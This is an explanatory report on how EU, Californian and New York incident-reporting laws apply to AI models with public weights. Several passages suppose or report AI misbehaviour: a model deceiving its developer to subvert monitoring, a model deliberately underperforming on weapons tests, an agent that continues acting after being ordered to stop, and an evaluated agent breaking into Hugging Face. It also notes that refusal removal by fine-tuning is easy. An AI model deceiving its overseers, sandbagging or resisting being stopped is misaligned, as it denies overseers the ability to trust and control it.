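# Incident Reporting and Corrective Action for AI Models Whose Weights Are Public

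## What duties follow a model after release, and what changes when its weights are public?

Incident reporting for AI models means telling a public authority when a model already in use has caused or contributed to serious harm. Corrective action is whatever the developer then does to stop the harm or make it less likely to happen again. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most measures for managing AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law. The European Union, California and New York now have laws that require developers of the most capable models to report incidents, though New York's doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

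A company that runs its model on its own machines can meet such duties without much trouble. Many developers instead post their model's weights on a public website for others to download. The laws still apply to these developers, but they have given up most of the usual means of complying.

### Weights and what people do with them

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model turns inputs into useful outputs, and they hold almost everything that an expensive training run achieves. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. In October 2026, the French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter model Mistral Large 4 on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

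A model that anyone can download in this way is an open-weight model, whatever its licence. Open source is a stricter term, because the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that met this requirement. The distinction hardly matters for incidents, because a person needs only the weights to run or change the model.

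The most common way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, while someone else might fine-tune the same model so that it no longer refuses to help with a crime. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes removing refusals this way as cheap and easy. It also cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training with changes that looked harmless and that standard tests often failed to flag.

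People also merge the weights of several models, compress them to fit smaller machines, or edit them directly. All the results are derivatives, and people make derivatives of derivatives. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave Chinese dominate open frontier models* reports that, by Hugging Face's count, the Qwen family from the Chinese company Alibaba has more than 113,000 derivatives, or over 200,000 models if every repository tagged Qwen is included. These counts cover only published files, many of which may have no users, and leave out derivatives that people keep private.

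### How a released model reaches its users

Some users of an open-weight model never download the weights. They use the developer's own service, which runs the model on the developer's servers. The developer can then log users' questions and the model's answers, block an account, or put a filter in front of the model. It can also replace the model with a corrected version, which every customer of the service then gets immediately, whether or not they want it.

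Others use an inference host, a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access. Such hosts handle a large part of the traffic. In July 2026 the top five models by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach hundreds of competing models, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). An interviewee in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explained that releasing the weights appeals to model developers who are short of chips because it lets them draw on computing capacity that other companies have already paid for. But the host then holds the logs, and the original developer cannot block a user or swap the model unless the host agrees to help.

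The remaining users run a copy themselves, on a rented server, in a company's data centre or on a machine with no internet connection. The person running the copy may be the only one who knows it exists.

iXBT's *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports that Mistral adjusts its safeguards based on live monitoring, but warns teams who host Large 4 themselves that the protections on its servers do not come with the download, so they have to build their own. Mistral also reports that Large 4 refuses an average of 96.6% of harmful requests across three public tests, which it says is the highest rate among open models. That figure describes the model as Mistral released it and may not hold for copies that others have fine-tuned.

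Release is also irreversible. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write that open-weight models "come with no undo button", since people can copy the files and pass them on indefinitely. If Mistral deleted Large 4 from Hugging Face, this withdrawal would stop new downloads from that page, but it would not be a recall, because every copy that people had already made would keep working.

### The three laws

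Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to "keep track of, document, and report", without undue delay, relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). A serious incident is an event that leads to one of the grave harms the Act lists.

California came first among the American states. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Governor Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with amendments that brought it close to the Californian law. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* finds their scope nearly identical. Both laws require reports of critical safety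 incidents, which they define by the same four categories.

The two state laws are less direct than EU law on corrective action. Neither requires a developer to make any particular fix after an incident. Both require a large developer to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and to comply with that framework. The corrective action it must take therefore depends a good deal on what it promised in the framework.

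All three laws decide who is covered mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model above 10^25 operations is presumed to have systemic risk. A provider may argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In the two states, the threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26, and compute alone determines whether a model is over it. The count there includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that the developer adds to an earlier model.

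The states then add a revenue test. Every frontier developer, however small, must report incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, must also publish the safety framework and send the authorities summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The civil penalties for failing to report an incident also apply only to these large developers, so a small company with a frontier model must report incidents but does not face those penalties.

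| Law | Models and developers covered | Who receives the reports | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk: above 10^25 operations by presumption, others by designation | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | From 2 August 2025; from 2 August 2027 for models already on the market before that date |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers (models above 10^26 operations), with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Office of Emergency Services | From 1 January 2026 |
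| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, for models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York | An office within the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |

The EU duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them with fines began a year later, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models. *Article 111* of the Act gives older models extra time. A developer that released its weights in the spring of 2025 has until the summer of 2027 to comply, by which time its model may have been circulating for more than two years.

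### Why open release does not remove the duties

The AI Act's exemption for open models does not cover incident reporting. The European Commission's *Article 53* frees providers of models under a free and open-source licence from two documentation duties, provided that the weights and certain other information are public. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Under Article 55, only providers of models with systemic risk must report incidents, and they must do so whether or not the weights are public.

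The European Commission counts offering a model for download as a way of placing it on the EU market, along with offering it through a cloud service or paid interface. This includes models from companies based outside the EU. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

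The state laws also cover the publication of weights, through their definition of "deploy". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted text, defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same words. Publishing weights clearly fits this definition, which affects the report that a developer must publish when it releases a model. The duty to report incidents is broader. It covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and neither text requires the developer to have been running the model.

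Another sign that the legislators had open release in mind is that both laws require a large developer's framework to cover the security of *unreleased* weights. That qualifier would have little point unless some developers release their weights. New York's geographical limit will rarely exempt a developer whose weights are public, because the act covers frontier models "operating in whole or in part" in the state. On a plain reading, one copy on a server in Albany would be enough for the act to apply.

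### Which open-weight models are over the line

This is hard to say because developers often do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. The rule counts only active parameters because many large models use only part of their weights for any one token.

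Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, probably falls under the EU duties and probably not under the American ones. A commenter under *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives it 104 billion active parameters. By the rule of thumb, it would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 once its training data exceeded about 16 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount for a large model. It would pass the states' threshold of 10^26 at about 160 trillion tokens, which would be remarkable. This estimate relies on a forum comment and a guess about the data, and it leaves out reinforcement learning, which also counts toward the thresholds.

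Mistral Large 4's status is less certain. It would pass the EU threshold with fewer than 2 trillion training tokens if all of its trillion parameters were active, or with about 17 trillion if only a tenth were. Both amounts are well within reach, so the EU duties very likely apply. Whether the model also passes 10^26 depends on the active share and the training data, neither of which can be determined from its total size. Mistral released it after August 2025, so it doesn't get the extra time that older models have.

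Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, uses performance as a guide to training compute when developers disclose too little. It looks for models that score at least as well on benchmarks as the weakest models known to exceed 10^25 operations, and then estimates their compute. The method is reasonable for finding candidates, but a good score can also come from training on a stronger model's answers. Counterpoint Research describes how DeepSeek trained six smaller models on answers from its R1 model, and they picked up much of R1's reasoning ability. A model trained this way may look as if it used more compute than it did.

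The first model that Epoch AI estimated to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI expected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. That projection covers notable models in general, not just open-weight ones, so few or no open-weight models may be subject to the state laws when New York's takes effect. Under California's process for revisiting the threshold, its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

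Suppose a model is over the threshold, and a fine-tuned copy, running on a server rented under a false name, carries out an attack that shuts down a hospital network. The developer has no log of the attack and no account to look up. It may learn of the incident months later from a newspaper, or never, and even the victims may not know which model was involved. If the developer does find out, it can write its report, but it cannot shut down the copy that carried out the attack or correct any of the others.

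## What must a provider report under the EU AI Act?

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires the provider to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents. The provider is the company that places the model on the EU market, normally its developer. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes the one-sentence provision in full.

The Act states the reporting duty in one sentence, so most of the detail comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, covers incidents in Commitment 9.

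### The duty, phrase by phrase

Keeping track of an incident means collecting information about it as it comes in, documenting means recording and storing that information, and reporting means sending it to an authority. Tracking and documenting begin before there is anything to report. According to one of the Code's recitals (the explanatory passages before the rules), the relevant information may have disappeared or become fragmented by the time a company hears of an incident, so signatories agree to set up their processes in advance.

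A company that has published its model's weights has no logs from copies that other people run, so it can prepare only what it controls. It can record exactly which files it released and when, keep its test results, list the hosts it knows about, and publish a contact address for the public.

The Act does not define "relevant information" or set a number of days for "without undue delay". The Code lists the information to report and sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

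The requirement to report "possible corrective measures" means the provider must tell the authority which steps might deal with the incident, but it does not, on its own, require the provider to take them. However, Article 55 also requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and under the Code an incident can reopen that assessment. Each signatory files a report with the AI Office explaining why it considers its model's risks acceptable, and must update the report if an incident seriously undermines that explanation. An update can also be required after a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't, or after an incident involving a similar model from another company.

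Providers must always report to the AI Office, and to national authorities "as appropriate", which the Act does not explain. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, suggest what the phrase means. They confirm that the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. They also give the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems built on such a model when the same company or group makes both. If an unrelated firm builds a product on downloaded weights, a national authority will usually supervise the product while the AI Office supervises the model. Providers of open-weight models will therefore probably have to report to both more often than their competitors do.

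### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
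- serious harm to property or the environment.

An incident is serious only if one of these harms occurs. If a model explains to a user how to sabotage a power station and the user does nothing with the answer, there is no serious incident.

DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) notes that many terms in this definition are vague or undefined. In the earlier example of an attack that shuts down a hospital network, if the staff restore the network after three days, the disruption is serious but arguably not irreversible. If a patient died because of the outage, the incident is clearly reportable under the first heading. If no patient was harmed, the provider has to decide whether the hospital's losses amount to serious harm to property, for which the definition sets no minimum amount.

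Harm to fundamental rights is the only one on the list without the word "serious". On a plain reading, an employer's recruitment tool that unlawfully rejects older applicants may have caused a serious incident, even if it affected only a handful of people. Thousands of such tools could be running a popular open-weight model, and the model's developer would hear about almost none of them.

The Code also sets a reporting deadline for a "serious cybersecurity breach", a category that does not appear in Article 3(49). Its examples are the theft of model weights and cyberattacks. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority, so a breach that leads to none of the four harms probably falls outside Article 55. Theft is irrelevant to a developer that has published its weights, but cyberattacks remain relevant because anyone can carry one out with a downloaded model.

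### A definition about systems and a duty about models

Article 3(49) is about AI systems, while Article 55 binds the providers of models. A system is a product built around a model. It includes the interface, the standing instructions and any filters, and sometimes permission to send emails or delete files. The developer of an open-weight model supplies one part of the system and may never learn what the rest contains.

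This mismatch gives a provider only a weak excuse for not reporting an incident on the grounds that its model worked perfectly and somebody else's system went wrong. The definition covers an "incident or malfunctioning", so it can include cases where the model works properly, such as when it writes effective attack code for a criminal.

Recital 115 of the Act also supports applying the duty to incidents caused by the use of downloaded copies. It applies the duty where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Recitals don't create obligations by themselves, but courts rely on them to interpret the articles. The Code defines the use of a model as use "by the Signatory or other actors", which includes a stranger with a downloaded copy.

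The recital and the Code differ on how closely the model must be connected to the harm. The recital requires the model's use to cause the incident. Under the Code, it is enough that the model's involvement led to the harm indirectly, or that the signatory has good reason to suspect it did.

A logistics company might use downloaded weights to build an agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own), then give it a vague instruction to tidy up old files and permission to delete anything. If the agent deleted a crane's maintenance records and the crane later collapsed and injured a worker, the model's developer could argue that its model didn't cause the accident, because the company's carelessness contributed at least as much. Under the Code, the developer would still have to report the accident, because the model was involved. The Code's test is the safer guide even for a developer that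 has not signed the Code, since Article 3(49) includes indirect effects.

But the developer can't apply either test until it knows about the vague instruction and the permission to delete, and only the logistics company can tell it about them. The Code makes some allowance for this by requiring signatories to document how their model fits into AI systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". Measure 9.2, which governs the contents of incident reports, has a similar limit, "the best of their knowledge".

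### The nine items in a report

Measure 9.2 lists nine items that a signatory must track, document and report. A useful test of the list is a version of the hospital attack in which the attacker ran an unmodified copy of the model on the rented server and the police told the developer about it six weeks later.

| What Measure 9.2 requires | What the provider can supply without the attacker's logs |
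|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates, or the best approximations | Usually available from the victim, the police or the press |
| 2. The harm and who suffered it | Usually available from the same sources |
| 3. The chain of events | Only what the victim or investigators have reconstructed |
| 4. The model involved | Only as certain as the evidence that others have found |
| 5. A description of the material that sets out the model's involvement | Whatever others pass on, which may be nothing |
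| 6. The provider's own response | Everything |
| 7. Recommendations to the authorities | Everything |
| 8. Root cause: the model's outputs, the inputs behind them, and any failure or circumvention of safeguards | Very little beyond tests on the provider's own copy |
| 9. Connected patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses | Only patterns in the provider's own service or in public sources |

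The first seven items belong in the initial report, and the root cause and the patterns can come later. This helps the provider of an open-weight model, because the item it is least able to complete is not due in the initial report.

The hospital can tell the developer when its network went down and what the consequences were. Its records may show how the attacker moved between machines, but they won't show what the attacker typed into the model, how often the model refused, or which of its answers were useful. Those exchanges took place on the rented server, and the attacker may have deleted or never saved them.

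Even the fourth item, the name of the model, can be difficult to establish. A company that finds an attack in its own service can look up which version of the model produced each answer. But in the hospital case, the police might have strong evidence, such as a seized hard drive containing the weights, or only a suspect's boast on a forum.

The root-cause analysis is affected most. But the developer has the same weights as the attacker, so if investigators recover the attacker's inputs, the developer can run them on its own copy. The answers may differ from the originals, because most systems choose words partly at random and the attacker may have used different settings or instructions. Still, a few hundred runs would show whether the model usually helps with such a request. Without the inputs, the developer can test its own versions of what the attacker probably asked, but this would show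 only that the model could have contributed to the attack, not that it did.

If the copy ran at an inference host, the host may well have the logs, but Commitment 9 gives the developer no power to demand them. The Code's recitals encourage signatories to cooperate with licensees and with companies that build on their models, including through agreements to share information. A developer that has a commercial contract with a host could add a term requiring the host to share incident logs. If the host downloaded the weights under an open licence, there may be no contract to negotiate.

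A signatory that lacks some of the required information must say so in the report. According to act legal, this means signatories must report what they know but needn't immediately provide information they can't yet get. That reading is sensible, but it means a report on an open-weight model can be mostly blank and still comply with the Code.

Measure 9.2 requires signatories to investigate the causes and effects of incidents, so a provider can't simply report eight items as unknown and stop. Commitment 9 also requires resources appropriate to the severity of the incident and the degree of the model's involvement. After a death, that should mean at least contacting the victim's family, the police and any host that might hold records.

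The two items that the provider can always complete may be the most useful. The AI Office can learn from the press that someone attacked a hospital, but it is much less likely to know that a particular safeguard is easy to remove, that a newer version resists the same attack, or which hosts to warn. The provider may know all of this without having seen any logs.

### Keeping records and admitting fault

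Under Measure 9.4, a signatory keeps its incident documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. It would have to keep records of a 2031 incident until at least 2036, even if it had stopped offering the model long before.

The Code also requires signatories to keep general documentation about a model, including its architecture, evaluations and safety measures, for at least ten years after it goes on the market. For Mistral Large 4, that period ends in October 2036. Copies of the weights may outlast this documentation, although by then few people are likely to choose such an old model for anything dangerous.

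A company might hesitate to write down how its model contributed to a death, and under the root-cause item it must describe any safeguards that failed. A recital in the Code addresses this concern by stating that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". According to act legal, the Commission has taken the same position, which resembles EU privacy law, where notifying the authorities of a data breach doesn't automatically lead to sanctions. The firm adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

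That caution is reasonable because the recital belongs to a voluntary code and would not stop a victim's lawyer from trying to obtain the report and use the facts in it. The report would be awkward for a developer that had published its weights if the developer's own analysis showed that anyone could remove the model's refusals in an afternoon.

### Where the Code treats public weights differently

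The clearest difference is in Commitment 6, which covers security. Signatories must protect a model against theft and unauthorised access until its weights are "publicly available for download or securely deleted". A model is also exempt if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download. Each strong open release can therefore end the security commitment for weaker models that other companies have kept private.

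It makes sense for Commitment 6 to end when the weights are published, since guarding a file that the developer gives away would be pointless. But the developer then no longer has to keep the registry that the Code calls for, which lists every device and location where the weights are stored and would have helped with incidents.

Commitment 9 applies "along the entire model lifecycle", and neither the commitment nor its four measures contain an exception for public weights. Commitment 6 does contain one, so the natural conclusion is that reporting under Commitment 9 continues after release, whoever is running the model.

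Under the Code, post-market monitoring lasts until "the retirement of the model from being made available on the market". A developer that withdrew its weights from every site under its control could argue that its post-market monitoring was over, even though copies that others had downloaded would keep running. Commitment 9 would still require it to report an incident it heard about afterwards, and Measure 9.1 would still require it to review outside sources such as press and police reports.

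Commitment 9 of the Code has no exemption for small and medium-sized companies, although the Code's recitals mention that they may be exempt from some reporting commitments.

### Who has signed, and what binds the others

The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Mistral, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, all of which have released some models with public weights. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the incident rules. Meta, then the best-known American publisher of weights, had announced in July that it would not sign. The large Chinese developers of open-weight models, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, were not on the list either. Companies can still join the list.

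According to that list, the developer of Mistral Large 4 has accepted Commitment 9, but Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, has not. If Kimi K3 has systemic risk, Article 55 would still require Moonshot AI to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay, but the company would not have promised to supply the nine items or to keep its records for five years. Under Article 55, a provider that relies on neither an approved code nor a European standard must demonstrate another adequate way of complying, which the Commission then assesses. The Commission is likely to compare the company's proposal with the Code.

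Under the Code's stated objectives, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*, adhering to the Code is a way to demonstrate compliance with the Act but is not conclusive evidence of it. A signatory that files its reports on time but carelessly could still be in breach of the Act.

It is also unclear how well prepared these companies are. The Future of Life Institute, in a comparison of developers that cites material up to October 2025, found no information on a serious-incident reporting framework at Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI, although the last four had signed the safety chapter. The companies may have internal procedures that they don't publish.

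For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the same comparison points to Chinese rules from 2023, which require providers of generative AI services to remove unlawful content, adjust or retrain their models where necessary, and report to the authorities. The companies therefore have some experience of reporting to a government, but the rules are mainly about unlawful content and are not directly tied to catastrophic events. The rules also apply to services that the companies run themselves. Z.ai told the institute that it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, but it cannot do this for downloaded copies.

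More companies may soon have to investigate incidents. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. In a statement published with the chapter, they warned that the Act's compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise or supplement it. If the Commission does neither, many of the providers who must investigate incidents will be much smaller than the drafters expected.

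### The template, the guidance and the Omnibus

On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* explains that the template's fields follow the information required under Commitment 9, and that providers can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c). The Commission said it aimed to promote consistent and transparent reporting, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025).

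act legal noticed that the template had no clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final, although the Code requires all three kinds. For open-weight models there is another gap, in the underlying list. None of the nine items covers whether the model was running in the provider's own service, at an inference host or on a private copy. A provider can explain this under the chain of events, but if each provider does so in its own way, the AI Office will find it hard to count how many incidents involve downloaded weights.

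Providers have less help with interpretation. In September 2025 the Commission issued draft guidance on serious incidents, with worked examples and a separate template, for makers of high-risk AI systems, who report under Article 73. The guidance explicitly excludes reports on general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025). It does discuss the Article 3(49) definition that both duties share, so a model provider can still use it to see how the Commission interprets "serious incident". It doesn't explain how much a model provider must investigate when the system belongs to a third party it doesn't know.

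There appears to be no public count of the incident reports the AI Office has received about models in general or open-weight models in particular. The reports are unlikely to become public, because the Code places them under the Act's confidentiality rules. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether few incidents have occurred or providers have failed to notice or chosen not to report them.

The Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, left the duty in place. It postponed obligations for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months, but the explainer *Digital Omnibus on AI* finds that it did not roll back any rules already in force, which included Article 55.

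The Omnibus does address open release in its bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans cover some systems that were not designed for this but lack reasonable safeguards. When users get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures, provided that these are reasonable given the system's "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". European Union lawmakers therefore accepted, for these bans, that a provider can do less about a model after releasing its weights. They added no such wording to the recital on model incidents. A provider could cite the passage by analogy to explain to the AI Office why it lists so few possible corrective measures. The AI Office could reply that the provider must still report the incident, even if it can do little to correct it.

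## Which incidents must be reported in California and New York?

California and New York require reports of far fewer events than the EU does. Under the EU's definition, a single death can make an incident reportable even if the model contributed to it only indirectly. In the two states, a death counts only if it happened in one of a few specified ways, most of which are defined as if the developer still had some control over the model.

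Both states call a reportable event a critical safety incident and define it by the same four categories. In the RAISE Act's text, as the New York State Senate published it, they are:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised modification or exfiltration of them (copying them out of a protected system), "that results in death or bodily injury";
- harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
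- loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The bodily injury doesn't have to be serious, so a broken wrist would be enough. Deception is the only category that requires no harm, but deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

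### The scale of a catastrophic risk

The categories for catastrophic harm and deception both depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. All of the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

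- provides expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or its user.

Publishing weights counts as deployment under both laws, so the disaster can involve a stranger's copy of the model. The developer would have a weak argument that it couldn't have foreseen the stranger's actions if the stranger had simply removed the model's refusals, since doing so is easy and the method is well known.

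The cyberattack item covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision. Suppose a criminal gang uses a downloaded model to write its attack code, but its members choose the victims and approve each step. Even if the attack causes $3 billion in damage, the item doesn't cover it, because the gang supervised the model. The weapons item doesn't cover it either, because it lists only four types of weapon and cyber weapons aren't among them. To tell whether such an attack was reportable, the developer would have to know how closely the attackers supervised the model, and the evidence would be in logs the developer doesn't have.

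The definition also has three exclusions. The first covers information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore point to a chemistry textbook that contains the same instructions, but not to another company's chatbot. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Developers of open-weight models may rely on this exclusion often, because people they don't know build their models into many kinds of products.

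It is less clear whether the harm must pass the thresholds before a developer has to report it. The word "materialization" suggests that it must. If so, a developer would not have to report that its model gave expert help with a chemical attack that killed 30 people and injured nobody else. One could also argue that the developer would have to report the attack, because the deaths resulted from an existing risk of a much larger disaster. The first reading fits the wording better, but few developers would want to rely on it after such an attack.

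### "Unauthorized" access to weights that anyone can download

Neither law defines "unauthorized", and for open-weight models the meaning of that word decides most cases in the weights category.

Under a permissive licence, anyone may download and change the weights. If someone removes the model's refusals and uses the result to hurt a person, both the access and the modification were authorised, so the developer does not have to report the injury under this category.

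Other licences forbid particular uses, such as making weapons. Someone who breaks such a licence had permission to download and modify the weights, but not to use them that way. The category covers access, modification and exfiltration but not use, so the incident probably falls outside it. A lawyer could argue that the permission was conditional, and that someone who downloaded the weights intending to break the licence never had it. But the reporting duty would then depend on the intentions of someone the developer doesn't know.

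A licence might also forbid a particular modification, such as removing safeguards. Anyone who removed them anyway would have modified the weights without authorisation, and the developer would have to report any resulting injury. Two companies could release equally dangerous models that lead to the same injury, yet only the company with the stricter licence would have to report it. This gives developers a small reason to choose a permissive licence, which lawmakers probably did not intend.

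The weights category applies more clearly when somebody tampers with someone else's copy. For example, a hacker might break into a hospital's server and alter the weights of its downloaded model so that it recommends dangerous doses. If a patient were harmed, the incident would be reportable on a plain reading, because the hospital didn't authorise the change and the category doesn't specify whose copy or whose authorisation matters. The case would be clearer still if an intruder got into the developer's Hugging Face account and replaced the published files with sabotaged ones.

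### Losing control of a copy

If "loss of control" meant only loss of the developer's control, this category would not apply to any downloaded copy, because the developer never controlled it.

A broader reading, which includes a user's loss of control, is more convincing. The loss-of-control category doesn't specify who must lose control. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its "frontier developer or user", so the legislators evidently had users in mind as well. The New York State Senate's text also contains a finding that timely reports are essential for informing public authorities about emerging risks, and an authority has as much reason to hear about a model that escaped its user as about one that escaped its developer. However, a court might think it significant that the drafters mentioned the user in one definition and not in the other.

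Even on the broad reading, careless instructions probably don't amount to loss of control. In the earlier example, a logistics company told an agent to tidy up old files and let it delete anything, and a crane later collapsed and injured a worker because its maintenance records were gone. The agent stayed within its permissions, so the company had supervised it badly but had not lost control of it. If the company had ordered the agent to stop and it had kept deleting files through another account, the worker's injury would fit the category. Only the logistics company's records would show which had happened.

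### Deceiving a developer that isn't there

The deception category is the hardest to apply to public weights. The model must deceive its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. If a copy on a hospital's server hides its actions from the hospital's IT staff, it isn't subverting the developer's controls, because the developer has none there. The category still applies to training, the developer's internal use of the model and any service the developer runs.

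It may also apply to deception discovered only after release. Suppose a model deliberately did badly on tests of its knowledge of biological weapons, and the developer relied on the results in deciding to publish the weights. A year later, university researchers show that the model had hidden what it could do. The tests were among the developer's controls, and the model had deceived the developer. The exclusion for evaluations wouldn't help the developer, because these tests were designed to measure knowledge of weapons, not to provoke deception. If the finding also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer would probably have to report it. Public weights make such discoveries more likely, since any researcher can test and examine the model without permission.

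### One death and a billion-dollar attack

A clinic runs an unmodified copy of an open-weight frontier model on its own server to check prescriptions. The model fails to flag a misplaced decimal point, and the patient dies.

A criminal builds an agent on the same model. He instructs it to break into company networks, lock their files and demand ransoms, then lets it run unsupervised for a month. It causes $1.4 billion in damage, but nobody is hurt.

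| Category | The clinic | The unattended agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No. The licence allowed the clinic to download them. | No. Nobody was injured. |
| Catastrophic risk | No. There was one death and no listed conduct. | Yes. The model committed a cyberattack and extortion without supervision. |
| Loss of control | Probably not. The model made a mistake, but the clinic could have switched it off at any time. | No. Nobody was injured. |
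| Deception | No. The model did not deceive its developer. | No. The developer had no controls on the criminal's machine. |

California and New York would not require the developer to report the death of the clinic's patient, even if the clinic called the developer the same afternoon and sent all its logs. The death would probably be enough to require a report in the EU.

The unattended agent is reportable in both states, but the developer could have trouble establishing that, because it would have to decide whether a month of break-ins at many companies was a single incident. The use of one agent and one instruction suggests it was, although a developer that wanted to avoid reporting could treat each break-in as a separate incident that caused far less than $1 billion in losses. It is also unclear whether the victims' lost income during the shutdown counts as "loss of" property. New York's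 law expressly excludes falls in share value. If the criminal had picked the targets himself, the human oversight might have been meaningful enough to take the attack outside the definition.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Such an attack would meet the high thresholds of the harm-based categories only if it injured someone or caused more than $1 billion in damage. It could still be reportable as deception if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The deception category would not apply if the agent were running on downloaded weights.

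### What a report contains and who can file one

Counsel Stack, a legal database, reproduces the section of SB 53 that sets out the contents of a report. There are four items, and New York's are the same:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain description;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

This is much less than the nine items in the EU's Code of Practice. A developer doesn't have to give a root cause, describe its response or propose corrective measures, and it can amend the report later if it wants. Apart from answering the question about internal use, it doesn't have to say whether the model was running on its own servers, at an inference host or on a private machine. The shorter list suits a company that has no logs. The hardest item is explaining why the incident qualifies, because that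 may depend on a damage estimate or on how closely someone supervised the model.

New York could expand the list. The RAISE Act allows the state's new office to adopt rules and to consider further reporting requirements, including "post-critical safety incident information". Such a rule could make developers explain what they did after an incident, which neither state's list now requires.

Members of the public can also report incidents through the same channels. This is particularly useful for open-weight models, because a victim, a host or a security researcher may know far more about an incident than the developer does. Each state must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. Neither law requires the state to tell the developer about a public report, so a hospital could report an attack to California without the developer learning of it.

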